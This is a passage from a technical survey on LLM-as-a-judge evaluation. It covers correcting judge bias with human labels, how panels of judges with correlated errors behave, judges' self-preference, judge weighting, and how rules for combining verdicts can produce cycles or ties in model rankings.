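The method had mixed results on real rankings. Lee and colleagues ranked six older models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates. They did this for 100 random splits and counted how often the resulting ranking exactly matched the full human ranking.

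| Judge | Matches before correction | Matches after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, using 40% of the votes | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped when the judge's own ranking was wrong. GPT-4.1's ranking was usually right already, so correcting it with a small set of labels mostly added noise.

Whether the judge saves any labelling depends on its accuracy. In the simplest case, half of a candidate's answers are correct, the judge is right equally often about correct and incorrect ones, and its verdicts are unlimited and free. The formula then gives the number of labels needed to match the precision of labelling alone:

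| Judge's accuracy | Labels needed, compared with labelling alone |
|---|---|
| 95% | 23% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 85.4% | 100% |
| 80% | 178% |

When a judge's accuracy is below about 85%, it's more efficient to use the labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough to beat labelling alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

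Other corrections can be more precise. Prediction-powered inference, for example, adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the labelled sample to the judge's overall score. Lee and colleagues found that it becomes biased when the share of correct answers in the labelled sample differs from the share in the benchmark. Their own method accounts for this difference.

Even a better formula can't remove the need for labels. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, correcting the judge's bias can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge. This limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no judge more accurate than they are.

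### Recovering a ranking without labels

Labels aren't needed to rank the candidates if the judge has the same error rates for every candidate and is better than chance. By the formula for p, p then rises with θ, so the judge's raw scores put the candidates in the right order. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two-level scoring, such as pass or fail, given enough prompts. The ranking can still be recovered if a judge's error rates differ only for its own answers, provided there are at least two judges and four candidates.

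With three or more levels, there is no such guarantee, even with unlimited prompts. In the following example, a judge gives 100 answers from each candidate a score of 1, 2 or 3:

| | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Candidate B | 36 | 24 | 40 | 2.04 |

If the judge is perfect, B is better. But suppose it gives a 1 to one in five answers that deserve a 2, and makes no other mistakes. It gave a 2 to 60 of A's answers and 24 of B's, but 75 and 30 deserved one. The true averages are then 2.15 for A and 2.10 for B, so A is better. The judge treats both candidates alike in each case, and its scores can't show which case is true, but human labels for a few of the answers it scored 1 could.

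Vossler and colleagues suggest testing whether a ranking holds under a range of assumptions about the judge's quality. When they did this on five benchmarks, rankings held on GPQA's science questions and SummEval's summaries, but not on Omni-MATH's mathematics problems.

The assumption of equal error rates is the weak point. The biases towards particular candidates in *JuStRank* and the family preferences in the previous section both violate it. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) fits a model to the verdicts of 20 judges to account for systematic differences between them. This can help when judges err in different ways, but verdicts alone can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes.

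### When people disagree with each other

Human labels contain errors too, and these make good judges look worse. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will match only 80% of them. A judge that is right 90% of the time will match 74% if its errors are unrelated to the label errors (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The gap between the two judges shrinks from 10 points to 6, so it takes more labels to detect.

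How much this matters varies from one dataset to another. Yang and colleagues compared the best judge's kappa with the agreement between people:

| Dataset | Kappa between people | Best judge's kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Judge's Verdict (technical questions) | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Judges can still improve on PandaLM. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge already agrees with people more than people agree with each other, so a higher kappa might not mean a better judge. Chatbot Arena votes are noisier still. When Lushtaku and colleagues relabelled 200 prompts from human-voted comparisons, their kappa with the original votes was only 0.2. Their judges' kappas of 0.11 to 0.17 look much less poor by comparison.

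With one vote per comparison, it's impossible to tell a voter's mistake from a judge's. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* reports that three judges from different developers all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons in which each picked a winner. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have chosen an answer that most people would reject. Voter error probably explains much of this overlap, because when the researchers combined the votes for each of 23 pairs of candidates, all three judges were wrong about only one pair. Random voter errors mostly cancel out in a ranking, so human rankings can be more trustworthy than individual votes.

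Several labels per answer make a fairer test possible, which is whether the judge could stand in for one of the people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical procedure for this that needs only a modest number of labelled examples. Across ten datasets and six models, some models could replace people on some tasks, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones. The test was designed for data in which the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement:

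1. Draw a random sample of items, and several human labels for each.
2. Make a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the human labels on each item.
3. Measure how well the labels agree in the original and in the copy.
4. Repeat with new samples. The judge passes if agreement in the copy isn't meaningfully lower.

About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, depending mainly on the task.

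A judge can pass such a test because it is good or because the people it replaces barely agree with each other, so the result needs to be reported with the human agreement figure. A judge that passes can still rank models incorrectly. Judge 1 in the first example chose the wrong winner even though it matched people on 88 of 100 prompts, which is more often than people match each other on many benchmarks. Counting how many of its errors helped each candidate would have exposed the problem.

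Some disagreement between judges and people reflects different preferences rather than error. Gera and colleagues point out that one person may want a short answer and another a detailed one, so there is no single human preference for a judge to match. If 60% of people prefer candidate A's short answers and 40% prefer B's long ones, a human ranking puts A first, and a judge that favors long answers will seem wrong. If the labels record who gave them, researchers can rank the candidates separately for each group, and a judge may match one group's ranking much better than the other's.

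## Building a panel of judges

A panel combines several judges' verdicts, usually by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. This cancels differences between the judges but not biases that they share. Suppose candidates A and B are equally good, and three judges' individual biases change A's lead over B by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 points. These average to zero, so the panel correctly finds a tie. But if A writes longer answers and every judge adds 0.4 points for length, the panel puts A ahead by 0.4, and thirty judges with the same length bias would make the same error. A shared bias also affects any study that treats a panel's vote as the correct answer, as Pombal and colleagues did with five judges on HealthBench.

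### Three small judges against one large one

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller ones from different developers. An earlier method had used several judges, but only large ones. Verga and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, all now outdated.

On three sets of factual questions, the judges decided whether an answer contained the reference answer. The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did, with kappas of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. On Arena-Hard, the panel's ranking was also closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for GPT-4. The panel cost seven to eight times less to run.

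Not all of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 came from combining judges. On the first set of questions, each small judge beat GPT-4 on its own, and the panel improved on the best of them by only 0.01. GPT-4's original prompt also lowered its score, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on the same questions from 0.63 to 0.73.

Combining judges reduced the errors that differ between candidates, which are the ones that matter for a ranking. On questions that take several steps to answer, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge assigned to a candidate with the accuracy human judges assigned. The standard deviation of these differences across candidates was 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel.

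### What each extra judge adds

Zhu and colleagues, whose five models graded one another on MT-Bench, derived a formula for how much a panel reduces the variance of a candidate's score. Suppose the candidate answers each of n prompts m times, and K judges, drawn at random from a panel of T, grade every answer. The variance of its average score is

V_prompt/n + V_answer/(nm) + V_rest/(nmK) + (V_judge/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

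- V_prompt is how much the candidate's scores vary between prompts. Only more prompts reduce this term.
- V_answer is how much they vary between repeated answers to the same prompt.
- V_rest covers everything else, including random noise in the grading and a judge's tendency to be harsher on some prompts than on others.
- V_judge is how much the judges' average scores for this candidate differ. More prompts and more answers don't reduce this term at all.
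- The last fraction adjusts for drawing from a limited panel. It is 1 with a single judge and 0 when the whole panel takes part.

For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, V_judge is 0.339. With one answer to each of 80 prompts and one judge, the first three terms add up to only 0.016. More judges shrink the judge term quickly:

| Judges used, out of five | Judge term | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.339 | 0.58 points |
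| 2 | 0.127 | 0.36 points |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.24 points |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.15 points |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues define the correct score as the average of these same five judges, so the last row doesn't show that five judges are always right. Any bias the judges share becomes part of the correct score. If we instead treat the five as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible judges, a typical error of about 0.29 points remains.

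Much of the variance between judges comes from some being more lenient than others toward all candidates alike, which can't change the ranking when the same judges grade every candidate. Among the top three candidates on MT-Bench (Gemini, GPT and Claude), this leniency accounts for about 94% of the variance. The other 6% is interaction, meaning that judges differ in which candidates they favor. It has a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, which is enough to reorder candidates this closely matched.

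### Three ways to spend the same number of calls

Every verdict costs one call to a judge. With five judges and five calls per prompt, a benchmark can have all five judges grade one answer, or collect five answers and have one judge grade each. In the second case it can draw the judges at random or take them in rotation, which Zhu and colleagues call CyclicJudge. If B is the number of calls per prompt, and we leave out the prompt term because it is the same for all three methods, the variances are:

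| Method | Variance | Top-1 flips, 5 calls per prompt | Top-1 flips, 50 calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges on each answer | (T × V_answer + V_rest)/(nB) | 27% | 2.5% |
| A random judge for each answer | (V_answer + V_judge + V_rest)/(nB) | 33% | 6.7% |
| Judges in rotation | (V_answer + V_rest)/(nB) | 20% | 0.2% |

Using all the judges on each answer removes the judge term but covers fewer answers. Picking judges at random covers more, but some judges will grade more answers than others by chance. Rotating the judges avoids both problems because every judge grades equally often. On MT-Bench, rotation had 27% to 40% less variance than random selection at five calls per prompt.

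The reference is again the five-judge average, so the 0.2% shows that rotation reproduces that average's result, not that Gemini is better than GPT. On MindEval, where the winner had a clear lead, none of the three methods produced any flips at five calls per prompt.

The comparison counts only judge calls. At five calls per prompt, rotation needs five answers from each candidate instead of one, and generating them can cost more than grading them. The gain from rotation also depends on the candidate. Gemini's and Claude's repeated answers varied so little in quality that the estimate of V_answer was zero. When V_answer is zero, the formulas show that having every judge grade one stored answer is as precise as rotation, and it also produces the crossed table needed to study interactions.

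Rotating judges across prompts is most useful when there is money for only one judge call per prompt. With 80 prompts and five judges, each judge grades 16 prompts. The prompts need shuffling first, or one judge might get all the mathematics prompts. The same judge should also grade every candidate on a given prompt, so that its leniency cancels out when candidates are compared.

### Nine judges that are worth two

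Averaging works best when judges make different mistakes. If k judges have equally variable errors and every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, the effective number of judges is

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

This equals k when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel of nine models from seven developers was worth. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were scored against the majority of 100 human labels per pair. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

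All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel also did little or nothing to improve on its best member:

| Task | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
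| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Some of the shared errors may be errors in the labels, since people often disagree about these sentences. But on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. Using the best judge alone also has a drawback, because identifying that judge requires reference labels.

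*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a similar pattern for scores. The median of three judges never beat the most accurate judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points of accuracy on student essays. The researchers picked the most accurate judge using the same data, which somewhat favours that judge.

In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a panel beat each of its members. The judges read product descriptions and decided whether a stated attribute, such as a colour, was correct, incorrect or impossible to tell. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judges. Their majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Yet the judges' errors were almost as correlated as those in Kohli's study, at 0.36, which makes the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

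Part of this success comes from how the researchers set the reference labels. Each description came with a label from the program that generated it. When the panel agreed with that label, as it did in 88.9% of cases, the researchers accepted it without a human check, so a judge that disagreed was counted as wrong even if it was right. An expert's audit implies that about 2.1% of all the labels were wrongly accepted this way. In the worst case for the panel, the best judge was right on all of these, and correcting them would lower the panel to 93.1% and raise that judge to 94.2%. This is unlikely, but the panel's true lead is probably smaller than 3.1 points.

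The mistakes of newer judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5, three Gemini models and five small open models. The table shows results for choosing the better of two answers on RewardBench and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related preferences.

| Panel | Effective number, RewardBench | Majority's accuracy, RewardBench | Effective number, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority's accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
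|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 90.0% | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| Five open models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The effective number of independent judges measures how much averaging helps, not how good the panel is. On RewardBench, the five open models have twice the effective number of GPT, Claude and Grok, but their majority vote is far less accurate. Adding the open models to the frontier models helped on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier models had little advantage over them.

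### Do shared mistakes carry over to the ranking?

These correlations come from single verdicts, and it is tempting to conclude that nine judges also give only two independent opinions about a ranking. That doesn't follow. Suppose the true difference between candidates A and B on each prompt is known, and write judge j's error in A's favour on prompt p as

t(j) + u(p) + v(j, p)

Here t(j) is the judge's steady tilt towards A, u(p) is a mistake that all the judges make on that prompt, and v(j, p) is the judge's own mistake. Both u and v average to zero over many prompts. The error correlation between two judges depends only on u and v, because a judge's tilt is the same on every prompt. After enough prompts, the ranking depends only on the tilts.

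If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.39, u contributes 0.39 of the variance and v contributes 0.61. On one prompt, the average error of nine judges has a variance of 0.39 + 0.61/9 = 0.46, which matches Kohli's 2.18 effective judges. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the variance to 0.0009, a standard deviation of 0.03 on a scale where one judge's error on one prompt has a standard deviation of 1. Adding prompts therefore averages out shared mistakes that remain however many judges are added. But if every judge favours A by 0.2, the panel will too, even if the judges' mistakes on single prompts are unrelated.

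The evidence on whether judges share biases is mixed. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, three judges often all disagreed with a voter, but they were all wrong about only one of 23 pairs of candidates. In *JuStRank*, most judges overrated the same model.

Different panels can produce very similar rankings. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three judges to grade 25 models' replies to people in crisis. A second panel, which shared no judges with the first, produced a ranking with a Spearman correlation of 0.996 to the original. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal writing with four judges, Kendall's tau stayed at 0.976 or higher when any one judge was left out, and no model moved more than two places.

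Such figures show that a ranking doesn't depend on one judge, but they can't reveal a bias that both panels share. They also look better when the candidates' scores are widely spread. Scores in DistressBench ran from 41% to 88%, yet only 11 of the 24 gaps between adjacent candidates were statistically significant. A direct test for shared bias is to calculate how much each judge overrates each candidate compared with people, then correlate those amounts between judges. This requires human labels for every candidate, and the correlation will be very uncertain if there are only a few candidates.

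Shared mistakes do cause problems for error bars. If ten judges each vote on 100 prompts, the 1,000 votes are not independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs and tested whether one side was significantly better. In up to 28% of the sets, treating the votes as independent gave a significant result, but treating each pair as one observation did not.

### Leaving out a candidate's own judge

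Panels often include models that are also being ranked, and a large panel dilutes their self-preference without removing it. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded one another's conversations about images, and all favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average and 12.9 at most. Averaging the eleven judges' scores reduces the largest bonus to about 1.2 points.

A small panel gives much less protection. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, used three judges. One of them, GPT-5.6-sol, gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Including GPT-5.6-sol's scores lowers Opus's average from 8.22 to 7.61. GPT-5.6-sol was the strictest judge in general, but it was much less strict with its own answers and was the only judge to rank itself first.

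The obvious remedy is to drop each candidate's own judge from its average. On the MT-Bench scores from Zhu and colleagues, this creates a new problem:

| Method | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average all five judges | 8.75 | 8.72 | 8.61 | Gemini, GPT, Claude |
| Drop each candidate's own judge | 8.47 | 8.73 | 8.64 | GPT, Claude, Gemini |

Gemini falls from first to third because the Gemini judge gives every candidate high scores. It gives these three an average of 9.74, while the other four judges give them 8.43. The second row leaves out that judge's 9.88 for Gemini but includes its 9.71 for GPT and 9.62 for Claude, so the three candidates are scored by panels of different severity.

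Removing the Gemini judge for every candidate would keep the panel equally severe for all of them. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how original models' outputs are, uses this check and found no sign of self-preference in its ranking. But on MT-Bench, GPT would still benefit from its own judge and would tie with Gemini at 8.47.

A better method is to compare each pair of candidates using only its neutral judges, as in the tilt test for self-preference:

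| Pair | Judges | Lead under each judge | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini over GPT | Qwen, Llama, Claude | 0.11, 0.17, 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gemini over Claude | Qwen, Llama, GPT | 0.06, −0.08, 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Claude over GPT | Qwen, Llama, Gemini | 0.05, 0.25, −0.09 | 0.07 |

The order is now Gemini, Claude, GPT. The method can produce cycles, because each pair has a different set of judges. Qwen and Llama are the two judges unrelated to all three candidates. Using only them avoids cycles but gives another order: Claude 8.51, Gemini 8.50, GPT 8.36. Qwen and Llama are also two of the weaker models.

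The leads in the pairwise table are within noise, so the three models are best treated as tied. The pairwise method still matters because dropping each candidate's own judge put GPT 0.26 points ahead of Gemini, a gap that looks real but comes entirely from judge leniency.

If candidates can't all have the same judges, another option is to estimate each judge's leniency from answers the whole panel graded, then subtract it. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, does this for five judges. Their leniency differed by as much as a third of the full range of ability among the candidates. Changing the judge shifted a candidate's ability score by up to 0.36 units without the correction and by no more than 0.06 with it. A new judge needs the same calibration before use.

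### Weighting judges by how well they discriminate

A simple average gives a judge that guesses as much say as one that reads carefully. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* adds a weight to the Bradley-Terry model. Judge k prefers candidate i to candidate j with probability

1/(1 + exp(−γ_k(s_i − s_j)))

where s_i and s_j are the candidates' strengths and γ_k is the judge's sensitivity. Software estimates the strengths and sensitivities together from the verdicts alone, without human labels. In one pool of eight judges, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a sensitivity of 3.5 and a distilled DeepSeek model 0.05. If one candidate is stronger by 0.5, Kimi would prefer it 85% of the time and the DeepSeek model 51%, so the DeepSeek model's verdicts barely affect the ranking.

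That pool deliberately mixed six weaker judges with two stronger ones. Weighting raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but this comparison favors weighting because the reference came from fitting the same weighted model to a larger set of verdicts. A comparison with human votes is fairer. On 20 older models from Chatbot Arena, the correlation with those votes was 0.996 with weights and 0.970 without.

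In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a similar model that uses the judges' probabilities instead of plain verdicts. It ranked texts better than simple averaging. The weight it gave each judge closely matched how rarely that judge's preferences formed cycles.

That result also points to the main weakness of these weights. They measure how consistent a judge is with the fitted ranking, not whether it is correct. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle. If most of the panel does the same, the fitted ranking will favor longer answers, and a judge that ignores length will get a low weight. *OSCAR* showed that a strong position effect also makes a judge look less sensitive than it is.

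Weights can fail even when all the judges are equally sensitive. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding answers. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but contains a fatal bug. A judge with coding expertise prefers A with probability 0.62, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it with probability 0.15. The panel prefers A only (0.62 + 0.15 + 0.15)/3 ≈ 31% of the time, and collecting more verdicts makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

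Their solution is to give each judge a term for its own systematic preferences, in addition to its sensitivity to the consensus. The model still ranks B first in the consensus, but it also shows that one judge firmly disagrees. Someone then has to check the code to find out whether that judge or the consensus is right.

Weighting does little to correct shared errors either. The judge-aware framework assumes that judges err independently once their sensitivities are known. Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy on human labels, which raised the panel's accuracy on the first set of sentence pairs only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights are therefore most useful when the judges vary widely in quality, though removing the worst judges may then work nearly as well.

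### Choosing the members

1. **Test candidate judges on the benchmark's own kind of answers.** Rein and colleagues compared all 455 possible panels of three with clinicians' labels on 75 conversations. The winning panel included Llama 4 Maverick, which came last as a candidate, so a model's own score on a benchmark is a poor guide to its value as a judge.
2. **Compare the panel with its best member.** If one judge is clearly more accurate on held-out labels, adding weaker judges may only dilute it.
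3. **Leave out candidates and their relatives.** If that isn't possible, include enough developers that every pair of candidates has at least three unrelated judges.
4. **Choose different models before different prompts.** In SynthAVE, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, and one model with three prompts 89.9%. Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured error correlations on reasoning problems of 0.68 for repeated runs of one model, 0.52 within a family and 0.47 across families.
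5. **Measure the error correlation instead of trusting the names.** The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93.
6. **Stop at about five judges.** In Kohli's data, five judges already provided 90% of the effective number that nine did. Money for further calls is better spent on more prompts.
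7. **Fix the members, the weights and the way of combining verdicts before seeing the ranking.** Otherwise, it is too easy to settle on the panel that favours a preferred candidate.

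## What to conclude when the judges disagree

After all the earlier checks, the judges may still disagree about which model is better in some pairs. The right conclusion about those pairs depends on why the judges disagree.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Judges can disagree by chance, because one judge is faulty, because a judge favours its own or a related model, or because they weigh real qualities differently. In the last case, neither judge is wrong. For a medical question, for example, one may prefer a brief answer and another a complete one. Each cause tends to produce a different pattern of interactions in a crossed table.

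| Cause | Pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | No pattern, and signs change when the judges grade again | Repeat the grading, or add prompts to shrink the interactions |
| One faulty judge | One judge's column differs from the others, which resemble each other | Compare that judge with reference labels |
| Favouritism | A large positive value where a judge grades its own model or a relative | Compare with neutral judges |
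| Different weights | Judges fall into groups, and each group raises the same candidates | Separate the prompts by the quality in question, such as which answer is shorter |

Averaging makes these patterns harder to see. Suppose one of five judges adds b points to one of five candidates, and the judges agree on everything else. The interaction is 0.64b for that judge and candidate, −0.16b in the rest of the judge's column and the candidate's row, and +0.04b everywhere else. The other four judges therefore seem to mark the favoured candidate down, although their scores are not unusual.

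A judge that ranks related models highly may be favouring them, or it may generally prefer a trait their answers share, such as brevity. The second explanation is more likely if the judge also favours brief answers from unrelated models.

A judge with an odd column isn't necessarily faulty or weak. Yu and colleagues found that GLM-4.5-Air followed the panel's consensus unusually strongly but also had unusually large preferences of its own. Weighting judges only by their sensitivity to the consensus would have given it extra influence. Ranking the models again without such a judge shows how much the ranking depends on it.

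### When majority voting goes in a circle

In the following example, Judge 1 cares most about completeness, Judge 2 about brevity and Judge 3 about caution.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 5 | 7 | 7.33 |
| Model B | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7.00 |
| Model C | 3 | 7 | 9 | 6.33 |

Suppose Judge 1 ranks three models A, B, C from best to worst, Judge 2 ranks them B, C, A, and Judge 3 ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle differs from one in a single judge's preferences, because each judge here has a consistent order. Averaging the ranks doesn't help, because each model places first, second and third once, so all three tie.

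The average score puts A first, but only because of how the judges space their scores. If Judge 1 had given C a 7 instead of a 3, C would still be last under that judge, but its average would rise to 7.67 and move it into first place.

If three judges ranked three models at random, they would produce a cycle 1 time in 18, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses the same figure in a proof. For a cycle to occur, the first judge can have any order, the second must have one of its two rotations (2 chances in 6), and the third must have the remaining rotation (1 in 6). Thirty models can be split into ten separate trios, so the chance of at least one cycle would be at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%.

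Real judges agree far more than this, so cycles should be rarer. In Zhu and colleagues' study, no three of the five MT-Bench judges produce a cycle. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) also found none in a comparison with a clear winner.

Cycles are more likely among closely matched models. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, divided 63 models into groups of seven with similar ability and looked at five Arena-Hard questions at a time. Majorities formed a cycle in 34.7% of 3,600 cases. The votes came from five questions graded by one judge rather than from five judges, and with so few votes, many of the majorities could be due to chance.

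In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found that ranking models by majority across several measures can produce cycles. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the briefest. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Three judges that each ranked the models by a different one of these qualities would produce the same cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, though they searched many combinations of measures to find them.

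Majority voting can produce a cycle only if the judges differ in more than one way. Suppose the models can be ordered from briefest to most complete, and each judge has a preferred point on that line and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority voting among an odd number of judges then always gives a consistent order.

### How the combining rule can choose the winner

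Even without a cycle, two reasonable rules can pick different winners:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean score | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6.67 | 1 |
| Model B | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.67 | 2 |
| Model C | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.00 | 3 |

B has the highest mean score, but A has the best median rank because two judges place it first. A and B tie on average rank, at 1.67. Which rule to use depends on why Judge 3 gave A a 3, which the scores don't show. If Judge 3 found dangerous advice that the others missed, that score should count heavily, as it does in the mean. The median is better if Judge 3 misread A's formatting, because it ignores the score.

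No rule avoids every such problem. Arrow's theorem, from 1950, covers any rule that turns every possible set of rankings of three or more models into one consistent ranking. Such a rule can't meet all three of these conditions:

- If every judge prefers A to B, the combined ranking does too.
- No single judge always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the judges order those two.

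Average rank breaks the third condition. In one of Gordienko and colleagues' examples, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which finished last, moved Claude to fifth, just behind GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

The choice of rule can greatly change a model's rank. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), counting how many rivals each model beat put code-davinci-002 first, while awarding points for each model's place on each test left it out of the top ten.

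*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had six models rank one another's answers and combined the rankings under eight rules. Seven rules produced rankings with an average Kendall's tau of 0.32 to 0.37 against Chatbot Arena's human ranking. The eighth, which eliminates one model at a time, averaged −0.24. A rule that ignored quality would average about zero, so the negative figure may come from a mistake in the calculation.

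A combined ranking depends on the rule used to combine the judges' results as well as on the judges, so it is worth trying a second rule. If two models change places under the second rule, the data don't support a claim about which is better overall.

### Ranking only the pairs that judges agree on

A partial ranking orders two models only if the judges agree on their order by more than noise, and leaves the rest tied. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies a similar rule to statistical uncertainty. It treats the order of two models as settled only if the confidence interval for their difference excludes zero. With several judges, the calculation is:

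1. Remove judges that fail a test of accuracy set in advance.
2. For each judge and each pair of models, subtract one model's score from the other's on every prompt, then average the differences.
3. Calculate a margin of error for each average, widened for the number of pairs. With six pairs, the multiplier is about 2.64 instead of the usual 1.96.
4. Place A above B only if A's lead exceeds the margin under every judge.
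5. Give each model a range of places. Its best place is 1 plus the number of models above it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number below it.

For example, if the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.15 and the margin is 2.64 × 0.15 = 0.4 points. Three judges give four models these scores:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Range of places |
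|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.4 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.17 | 1–2 |
| Model B | 8.2 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 7.90 | 1–3 |
| Model C | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 7.40 | 2–3 |
| Model D | 6.9 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.47 | 4 |

All three judges score A at least 0.6 points above C, and every other model at least 0.8 points above D. A and B are tied because Judge 3 scores B higher. B and C are also tied because B's lead under Judge 2 is only 0.3. An ordinary leaderboard would number the models 1 to 4 and hide both ties.

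The settled pairs can't form a cycle if every pair has the same judges. Under each judge, A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C, and the margin for A's lead over C is at most the sum of the other two margins. A cycle is possible if the set of neutral judges differs from pair to pair.

B is tied with both A and C, but A is above C, so the three can't share one place. A range of places for each model shows this better than a grade does. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) also gives each model a lowest and highest place. A published table should list the tied pairs and the lead each judge gives one model over the other, so that readers can see whether a tie comes from noise or from judges that disagree.

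If every judge must agree before a pair of models is ranked, one weak judge can block the ranking. On MT-Bench, including the Qwen judge would probably leave every pair tied because its scores fall in a narrow range. A milder rule ranks a pair if the average lead exceeds its margin and no judge clearly prefers the other model. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which grades employers, also treats close comparisons as ties. How close a comparison must be to count as a tie depends on whether ranking a pair wrongly would do more harm than leaving it unranked.

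### When to ask people

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that accepts a judge's verdict only when the judge is confident enough:

1. Collect human labels for a sample of comparisons. The main tests used 500.
2. Estimate the judge's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaging its probabilities.
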